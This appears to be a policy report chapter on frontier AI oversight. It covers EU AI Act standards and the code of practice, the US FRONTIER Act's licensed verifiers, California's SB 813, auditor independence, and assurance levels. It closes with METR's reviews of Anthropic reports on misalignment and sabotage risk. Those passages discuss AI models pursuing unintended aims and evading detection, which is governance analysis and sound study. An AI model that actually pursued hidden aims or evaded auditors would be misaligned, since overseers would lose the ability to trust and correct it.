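The AI Act set fixed dates for its duties to take effect, whether or not the standards were ready. By November 2025 the European Commission had decided that this was unworkable for high-risk systems. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have started the duties for these systems a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support was available, or on a fixed final date if that came first.

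Parliament and the member states chose new fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The law's explanatory recitals attribute the delay to the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

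Late standards have also given some products an exemption with no fixed end. A system already on the market before the new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. If the recruitment company starts selling its software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it can keep selling new copies without meeting the requirements. Providers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

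With fixed dates, companies know when to be ready, but nothing guarantees that the remaining standards will exist by then. The Omnibus also adds to the standards bodies' workload. Its recitals call on the Commission to request further texts, without undue delay, for companies that must follow both the AI Act and other product laws.

### A separate code for general-purpose models

None of this delayed the rules for the models that frontier AI laws cover. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models adequately. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked any standards body to write standards to support these duties.

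The Act provided for a code of practice instead. The AI Office, part of the Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. One was Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the drafts, and developers had separate workshops with the experts. Work began on 30 September 2024. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties took effect.

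About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

The safety and security chapter starts from a framework much like those California and Illinois require, but goes into more detail. A developer must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must define in advance the level of each risk it will accept, leave a safety margin, and send the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer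 has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

For security, the developer must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The explicit mention of insiders matters because Anthropic has excluded sophisticated ones, although a developer could still dispute how skilled an insider it must plan for. A developer must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, and unlike in Illinois, this duty applies even if no one was hurt.

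The code leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each company. Companies justify the level they choose, and two signatories can choose different levels. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is more like a regulator supervising broad principles than an auditor applying a finished standard.

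Signing the code also has less legal value than following a harmonised standard. A company can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard or a common specification brings the presumption of conformity. The Omnibus confirmed the code's limited status by removing the Commission's power to approve it through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under an existing law. Such approval could have given the code general validity across the EU.

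### Fallback powers that nobody has used

If standards fail, the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements it writes itself and issues in an implementing act. Following them creates the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore parts of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, but only when no suitable standard is available or expected within a reasonable time.

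By September 2025 CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, which met at least part of the test for adopting common specifications. But the Commission said in its February 2026 reply that it was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In July the Omnibus recitals still listed common specifications among the tools whose delay had made the original dates unworkable.

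The Commission's stated reason for not writing the requirements itself is that the standards process reflects the state of the art and the agreement of industry and society. Writing them would also have been difficult in practice, because officials would have faced the same unsettled questions with less time, and many of the experts who could help were already working on JTC 21's drafts. A power to step in is of little use unless someone starts preparing the replacement text before the deadline passes.

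The fallback for general-purpose models had clearer conditions. If the code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules by implementing act. The Commission and the member states accepted the code as adequate on 1 August, so these conditions were not met. The prospect of the Commission imposing rules may have encouraged companies to agree on a code, though nobody has shown that it did. The Omnibus recital on removing the Commission's powers over codes for general-purpose models mentions the power to approve a code, but not the power to impose common rules.

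Common specifications could in theory also cover general-purpose models, but the Commission would first have to ask the standards bodies for harmonised standards for them, which it has never done. If the code stopped working, for instance because several large developers withdrew, the Commission would have to make that request before it could adopt common specifications.

### Which lessons apply outside Europe

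A deadline does little when missing it has no consequences for the body that must meet it. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates and kept the work, and the delay harmed the people the Act was meant to protect. The breadth of the request also slowed the work. The Commission ordered standards on ten subjects together, whereas the American grid regulator got its physical security standard quickly by ordering one narrow text. A legislature could tell its agency to begin with the standards that auditors need first.

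Both of Europe's attempts to go faster gave the drafting to fewer people. Thirteen experts led the work on the code, and CEN and CENELEC turned to a small group for their six most delayed drafts. The code shows that a small group can produce a usable text quickly, but its drafters had an easier task than CEN and CENELEC. They did not need the consent of national standards bodies, and they could let each company set its own acceptable level of risk. Agreeing on a single level for everyone would probably have taken them much longer.

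Several of JTC 21's difficulties are specific to Europe. Its standards must suit products as different as recruitment software and medical devices, while a frontier AI law covers a handful of developers. National bodies from 34 countries vote on these standards. The Commission can request standards only from three recognised bodies, whereas Congress could let an agency choose among competitors. EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the Commission has a strong reason to examine them closely before citing them.

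An American standard-setter would avoid much of that, but it would have a smaller pool of independent experts and no established system of grants for consumer groups and trade unions. Unlike JTC 21, it would have a detailed text that most of the companies concerned have already accepted. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could use the code's safety and security chapter as a first draft of the minimum requirements for frameworks, and spend the time saved setting the levels of risk and security that the code leaves to developers.

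## Licensing private verifiers that propose their own methods

Europe waited years for a private committee to agree on standards that would suit everyone. Under another design, which needs no common standard, the government states the result it wants, private organisations propose ways to measure whether a developer has achieved it, and the government licenses the organisations whose methods it finds adequate. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations (IVOs) are verifiers of this kind.

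For example, a law might state that criminal gangs must not be able to steal a company's model weights. One applicant might propose hiring a team to attempt the theft, while another might propose monitoring the company's servers continuously. The government could license both, and each could improve its method without waiting for a committee. Officials would need to know enough to tell whether each method works, though they would not have to invent either one.

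### From regulatory markets to a model law

The idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a market in which governments set the outcomes, private regulators compete to sell oversight, and AI companies buy it from one of them. A private regulator gets and keeps its licence by showing that its approach achieves the government's outcomes.

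Hadfield and Clark want a market because they think regulation needs research. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) points out that drug regulators can draw on centuries of work in method and statistics, while good methods for predicting and constraining what AI systems do largely don't exist yet. Investors might pay to develop these methods if they could sell the results. But under the FRONTIER Act, only "very large" developers would have to hire an IVO, and there may be only five or six of those, so the reward for inventing a better test could be small.

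In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to the standards of a licensed private body, which would audit them once a year. In return, nobody could sue a developer for injury or damage that customers caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

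Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a phone. Without such protection, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. That is a fair criticism of lawsuits as a way to set standards. But a frontier developer can do far more about misuse than a telephone company can, which weakens the comparison. Ball's own list of tasks that only developers can lead includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. The threat of lawsuits gives developers one reason to do those things well.

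Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the proposal into model legislation. In Fathom's outline, government sets goals for safety and risk, IVOs write the technical criteria, and companies choose whether to seek certification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from June 2026, instead argues that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

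States have started cautiously. In April 2026, Virginia passed a law requiring a formal study of the model. Connecticut followed in May with a pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help companies in court but would not protect them completely.

Congress's version first appeared in Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. CAISI, the federal AI testing center, would have licensed the IVOs. Policy Gradients notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the center. Large developers would have hired an IVO to check whether they followed their own frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, leaves the compliance check to ordinary auditors and reserves IVOs for the biggest companies.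 It also moves licensing from CAISI to the new Under Secretary.

### What the FRONTIER Act asks of a verifier

Section 3(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require each applicant to submit a plan. The plan must set out:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods the applicant would use
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it
- how it would keep its methods up to date
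- which subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work

The Under Secretary, who can take advice from expert panels, may license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Read literally, the second condition is impossible to meet, because an IVO can find a weak safeguard but only the developer can fix it. Officials might refuse every applicant or treat the finding as a formality, depending on how cautious they are. A clearer rule would require a plan capable of detecting inadequate mitigation.

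The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its plan was misleading, that it has materially departed from the plan, that it is no longer independent, or that technology has made its methods obsolete. The IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. An IVO therefore has a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, and perhaps to recommend more precautions than it thinks necessary.

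Once hired, the IVO can see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO concludes that new information overturns an earlier verdict, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report.

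If an IVO reports that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate and recommends a better filter, the developer must respond, but section 5 doesn't plainly require it to install the filter. The penalties apply if a company fails to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to its report or publish the results. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so they might require the developer to act, but the penalty clause doesn't mention those rules. The Secretary of Commerce can restrict the model by emergency order only if the catastrophic risk is imminent.

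Fathom supports the bill but asks for this to change, so that the government can push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could make the change by adding a sentence that requires a developer to either carry out the IVO's recommendations or satisfy the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

Section 7 requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year on the market for IVOs, including how many are licensed, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out, and how independent they are of the industry. The first report is due a year after enactment, but the licensing rules could easily take longer than that, so the GAO may have no licensed IVOs to examine. A more lasting problem is that the bill does not require the GAO to assess whether the IVOs' verdicts are sound. Congress could have the GAO give several IVOs the same evidence and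 compare their conclusions.

### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

The whole licensing scheme depends on the bill's requirement that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could apply that requirement to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose a model speeds up drug research but might help a terrorist start an epidemic that kills a million people. Two IVOs assess its effects over one year. Both value a life at $13 million, close to the figures US agencies use, so the epidemic would cost $13 trillion.

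| | First IVO | Second IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the model | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of the epidemic | $13 trillion | $13 trillion |
| Chance that the model leads to it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected cost (chance × cost) | $13 billion | $26 billion |
| Verdict | pass | fail |

The only disagreement is over a tenth of a percentage point, and no existing test can measure a model's risk that precisely. The benefits are just as open to dispute, because the bill does not specify which ones count. If a competitor's model could already do most of the same drug research, the new one might add only $2 billion in benefits. An IVO that counted only that added benefit would fail the model even at the lower estimate of risk.

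Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, a model worth $1 trillion a year would pass the test with a 7 percent chance of causing the epidemic, because the expected cost would be only $910 billion. Few voters would accept that risk, especially since the people who died might never have used the model. The test also doesn't require cheap precautions. On the first IVO's figures, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $6.5 billion, yet the model passes without it.

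In practice, IVOs would probably propose something simpler, such as testing whether a model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. The Under Secretary would then have to decide whether passing that test shows that the benefits exceed the risk, which raises the same unanswered questions. The bill allows a partial solution, because the licensing rules must include minimum requirements for assessments. These requirements could specify which benefits count and how to value lives, so that IVOs would disagree only about evidence. A limit on risk that applies regardless of the benefits, or a duty to take cheap precautions, would be safer in the statute, because either would change the test that Congress wrote.

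Officials will not learn from experience which verifier was right, at least not for a long time. Even if the true chance of an epidemic is 1 in 500 a year, the chance of one over ten years is only about 2 percent. The IVO that passed the model would very probably keep a clean record and its licence. This is a serious problem for a design that expects private regulators to prove themselves by results. The design works better for frequent harms such as online fraud, where evidence arrives every month. For catastrophes, officials have to judge an IVO by its methods. Fathom concedes something similar when it writes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification more naturally than compulsory verification.

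### How California's bill lost its standards

California's SB 813 shows that such a law can drift far from the original idea. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill first concerned occupational therapists' records, then became an AI bill in 2025 with Fathom as its sponsor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records its later history.

| Version | Who would choose the verifiers | Who would write the safety standards | What a company would gain in court |
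|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney General | the private verifiers | a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Next version | Attorney General | the private verifiers, under minimum requirements from the Attorney General | a presumption that it took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut |
| Following version | a new state commission | the private verifiers | nothing |
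| June 2026 | a state agency, using the commission's criteria | the commission | nothing at first; a July amendment made an audit relevant evidence |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | nobody named | an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive |

The June version would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would have tested whether an AI system met California law, and an advanced standard whether it went substantially further, including whether its risk was appropriate to its purpose and the people it affected. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced standard. In this version the state would have written the criteria instead of the verifiers, but companies could still have chosen whether to take part.

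Business groups criticized the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Chamber also complained that the bill did not specify whether the standards had to go through the state's normal rulemaking procedure. TechNet objected that companies would face conflicting demands from California, Connecticut and Ohio, which was considering its own IVO bill. The objection about expertise had some merit, but the working groups the committee suggested could have addressed it.

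On 24 August the legislature removed the commission and both kinds of standard. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the change the next day but still opposed the bill. The amendments gave the trade groups much of what they wanted, though the timing doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes.

The governor signed what was left of the bill into law on 9 September. McNerney's office describes a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It takes effect on 1 January and does not require any developer to hire an IVO. The Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses.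 Applicants submit the methods they propose to use, and designated IVOs must report on their methods every year.

A companion bill, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, was meant to add a public registry of AI auditors. In June the two bills depended on each other, and SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed. On 1 July AB 1405 was pending in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The final text of SB 813 drops that condition, so the state can designate IVOs with or without a registry.

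Under the August amendments, verifiers still propose their own methods, but the state no longer specifies a level of safety for those methods to measure. An agency official can reject an applicant with no engineers, but has little basis for rejecting one whose tests are too easy. The Business Software Alliance similarly criticizes the law for having no meaningful criteria for judging whether a method is sound. It would prefer to rely on international standards, but so far these don't contain a threshold for frontier risk either.

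The clause about lawsuits has a related gap. It makes an audit relevant evidence if the auditor followed a standard "identified under this chapter", but the law provides no procedure for identifying one. The trade group fears that companies will feel pressure to buy audits in case someone sues. That might improve safety if the audits were demanding, but a company could also buy an easy one and present it in court.

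A bill in the New York State Senate is narrower but easier to apply. Under regulations due by July 2028, a state office would accredit verifiers to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. The bill avoids the argument over how much risk is acceptable by letting each developer decide.

### The case against letting developers choose

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this would ruin the design. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued securities could shop around for a good rating, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. An IVO that wants to be rehired would have the same reason.

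The small number of clients makes the problem worse. With six developers and three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income from work under the Act. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if the other two IVOs had no staff to spare.

Supporters answer that IVOs have reputations and licences to protect. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in Policy Gradients that no developer wants an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a lenient IVO can be quick, competent and cheap. A developer that has already decided to release a model has little reason to choose an IVO known for finding problems. Reputation would protect the public only if customers, investors or courts rewarded developers for choosing a strict IVO. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) notes that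 outsiders currently have no independent way to tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones.

The threat of losing a licence is a better answer. Weil replies that officials who could police the IVOs well enough could also assess developers themselves, which would remove much of the reason for outsourcing. This overstates the difficulty, because reviewing the methods of three IVOs and repeating some of their tests takes far fewer people than examining every large developer all year. But officials would still need real expertise, and the bill doesn't fund it.

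The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed IVOs from a legal risk that other professionals face. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and few would take the work without protection. But under this rule, a careless IVO would risk only its licence and reputation.

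Weil would replace IVOs with insurers. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would inspect the developer because it would have to pay for the harm. The proposal draws on the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil argues that this doesn't compromise the tests because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. Frontier AI, however, can hurt people who never chose to use it, so customers alone will not demand enough safety.

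This gives the verifier a good reason to be accurate, up to the limit of what it can pay. No insurer could cover a $13 trillion epidemic, so the premium would barely reflect the danger. Weil accepts this and would keep targeted public oversight of the most extreme risks. Insurance would therefore help most with the smaller disasters that the FRONTIER Act covers, such as a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage.

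Insurers may not want the business either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policies that exclude AI and a lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before they had loss records to base prices on, and that they could charge more where evidence is thin. CSIS recommends both improving the data and licensing IVOs. IVOs would complement insurance, since an insurer could hire one to inspect a developer and would want accurate findings.

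### Taking the choice away from developers

The more direct solution is for someone other than the developer to pick the verifier. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would create a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that selects and pays the assessors. Anthropic has also called for government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Pooled funding helps only if the developer also can't choose or dismiss its verifier, because otherwise the IVO still has a reason to please the developer.

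A statute could have the Under Secretary assign each very large developer an independent verification organization (IVO) by lottery from those with capacity and no conflict of interest. Each developer would pay a fixed fee into a fund. The assignment might last three years, to give the IVO time to learn how the company works, and the company could object only on grounds such as a conflict or a security concern.

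Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with the state regulator in which some factories received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment contributed. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the chance of an AI catastrophe.

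Under assignment, developers could no longer reward an IVO for working quickly or inventing a less disruptive test, which was part of the attraction of a market. The Under Secretary could restore some competition by giving more work to IVOs whose findings others can replicate. Assignment would also make differences between IVOs harder to defend. A company that draws a strict verifier in a lottery while its competitor draws a lenient one can fairly call the result arbitrary, a complaint it could hardly make if it had chosen the verifier itself. The government would therefore need common minimum tests before it could assign IVOs.

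Politics may be the larger obstacle. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning credit-rating agencies to certain securities. The Commission published its study in 2012 and never adopted the system. A legislature that wants assignment should require it in the statute instead of asking an agency to consider it.

If Congress won't go that far, the FRONTIER Act already offers a useful substitute by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill would be stronger if it required some of these assessments every year, let the Under Secretary choose a different IVO to do them, and made the developer pay. It could also require a developer that dismisses its IVO to explain why to the Under Secretary, and let the IVO reply.

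Government could instead examine developers itself. ARI would have officials test models and inspect each developer from the start. Accredited private verifiers would add to that work later, but only government could impose binding consequences. California's proposed ASSURE Act would similarly place state evaluators inside large developers. Either approach removes the incentive to shop for a verifier, but government would have to recruit many more experts than it would to supervise a few IVOs.

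## Setting the standards for how audits are carried out

Someone has to specify how auditors do their work, no matter who chooses them. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and two firms audit that promise. One spends three weeks reading the company's test reports, while the other spends six months, repeats some of the tests and interviews the people who ran them. Both can honestly write that the company kept its promise, and a reader of their verdicts can't tell that the second rests on much better evidence. An audit-process standard sets the minimum work an auditor must do and requires auditors to disclose how much they did.

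### What the standard has to settle

The rules in this table combine proposals by Brundage and colleagues with practice in financial auditing. For each rule, the last column gives a sign that it is failing.

| Element | A usable rule | A sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | the auditor owns no stake in the developer, sells it no other services, and uses no staff who worked there in the past two years | the auditor's staff regularly leave for jobs at the developer |
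| Competence | the named team includes people who have tested frontier models, secured large computer systems and audited company controls | reports describe policies at length and test results hardly at all |
| Access | the auditor decides what it needs, and reports every refusal | the developer supplies the same prepared folder each year |
| Evidence | every important finding rests on something the auditor observed, tested or repeated | most findings cite only what managers told the auditor |
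| Materiality | a failure counts if it could have changed a release decision or left a dangerous model less protected than promised | reports list many paperwork errors and no serious ones |
| Level of assurance | the report gives its level on a fixed scale and lists what the audit could not have detected | companies advertise that they "passed" without giving the level |
| Reporting | the regulator gets the full report when the developer does, and the public version identifies conclusions that depend on removed evidence | outsiders cannot work out why the auditor reached its verdict |
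| Oversight | a public body inspects the auditor's working papers, repeats some tests and can suspend the auditor | inspectors find the same faults every year and nobody loses the right to audit |

Materiality, which means how serious a failure must be before it affects the verdict, will probably cause the most arguments. Many financial auditors start by treating an error above about 5 percent of pre-tax profit as material, then adjust for the circumstances. AI safety has no comparable measure. A developer that ran 19 of its 20 promised tests would be 95 percent compliant even if it skipped the most important one, the biological weapons test on its most capable model. The rule in the table therefore bases materiality on what a failure could have caused.

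An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct assessment of the system it examined, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the public product may be well controlled while staff use an internal model with fewer restrictions, or the developer may relax a filter soon after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company with a secure public service may store its model weights carelessly. A standard can reduce these errors by requiring the developer to give the auditor a list of all its models, including internal ones, and letting the auditor choose which to examine.

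### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | A conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities; interviews key staff about governance | three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
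| AAL-2, moderate: months | some of the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | repeats a sample of the company's tests; checks that the audited model is the one in use; compares practice with policy | the company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
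| AAL-3, high: several years | everything about every model, and any process or decision | monitors continuously; accounts for computing use; reviews major decisions as the company makes them | the company has hidden no training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | tamper-evident logs, training data, weights, and facilities at short notice | checks the hardware itself; uses several independently selected teams; pays whistleblowers for evidence of hidden computing | the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

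The two lower levels differ from the two higher ones mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. At AAL-2, it can catch sloppy work, selective reporting of test results, and policies that staff ignore, but it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run. At AAL-3, the auditor should be able to detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for cases where a very suspicious party has to rely on the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

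A high level does not mean that a company is safe, because an AAL-3 audit could find with great confidence that its safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. A developer that only just qualifies as "large" under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.3 percent to that spending. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a legislature to accept AAL-1 from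 such companies, and the shortage of people who can do the work is a better one.

The levels are still a proposal. Before writing one into a regulation, an agency should have two teams audit the same developer at the same level and see whether they reach the same verdict.

### A clause that relies on generally accepted methods

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, governs the yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own frameworks. The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Like the similar clause in Illinois, this one refers to generally accepted methods that do not yet exist for frontier AI. Section 3(c) orders the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for the licensed verifiers that assess the largest developers, but sections 3 and 4 contain no equivalent order for the yearly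 compliance audits.

The clause settles some of the elements in the table. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, and neither the auditor nor the company being audited may have a financial interest in the other. The report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. These requirements are useful because a named person is less likely to certify work that was not done.

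The bill does not specify a level of assurance, which weakens its rule on access. The auditor is entitled to whatever access is "reasonably necessary" for its obligations. An auditor planning three weeks of document review needs much less access than one planning to repeat the developer's tests, so a developer could argue that the more ambitious auditor is asking for too much. If the law specified AAL-2, the developer would have to provide the access that an AAL-2 audit needs.

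The bill also requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations", but it defines neither term. One auditor could call the missing biological weapons test a material deviation in an otherwise compliant year, while another could conclude that it meant the developer had not substantially complied.

Overseeing the auditor would be difficult too. To protect its secrets, a developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to review documents on the company's premises. These limits are reasonable for model weights and descriptions of unfixed security flaws. But if the auditor leaves with no notes, an inspector can't later check whether the evidence supported the verdict. The auditor's working papers could stay on the premises in a sealed archive that only the auditor and the regulator can open. The Under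 Secretary would receive the final report unredacted, but under section 4(c) the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, who can sue developers, are entitled only to a redacted copy.

Section 4(e) prohibits knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish about new models, but it doesn't mention statements to auditors. American securities law has a specific rule against company officers misleading an auditor, and Congress could copy it here.

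The Under Secretary could fix part of this without new legislation. Section 3(e) permits regulations on the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for required reports, which would probably support a standard report form that includes the level of assurance. Using it to dictate how auditors gather evidence would be riskier, because a developer could object that the power covers only the reports, not the audits behind them. A safer option would be for Congress to require audits to follow standards that the Under Secretary issues or approves.

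### What METR had to decide for itself

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how many decisions an auditor has to make without such standards. The nonprofit METR reviewed part of the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

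That counts as a pass if the auditor has to say whether Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, but as a fail if the auditor has to say whether Anthropic's evidence establishes it. METR answered both questions, and a standard should require auditors to do the same.

Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, which counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. A standard would have to specify whether an auditor may accept a poorly supported conclusion because of evidence that the company never supplied. It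 should let the auditor use such evidence in its own estimate of the risk, but not give the company credit for it.

The wording of the claims creates another problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one especially serious possibility, severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, as "very unlikely". Two of the four supporting claims call it "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent. If a reviewer starts from even odds and treats the four claims as independent evidence, the odds multiply:

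0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of just under 2 percent, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four claims depend on the same underlying tests, the reviewer has little reason to go below 20 percent. The reviewer's judgment of how much the evidence overlaps can therefore change the estimate tenfold. A standard can require companies to attach numbers to terms like "very unlikely" and auditors to explain how they combined the evidence, though it can't supply the right number.

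Companies also revise their reports during a review. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. If an auditor publishes only its verdict on the corrected version, the public won't learn what was wrong with the first. Auditors should therefore report the significant faults they identified that the company then fixed.

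The limits on publication are the most serious problem. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. In November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, saying that the information could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. The FRONTIER Act makes the developer describe and justify its redactions. It should also let the auditor state publicly whether its verdict depends on the removed material.

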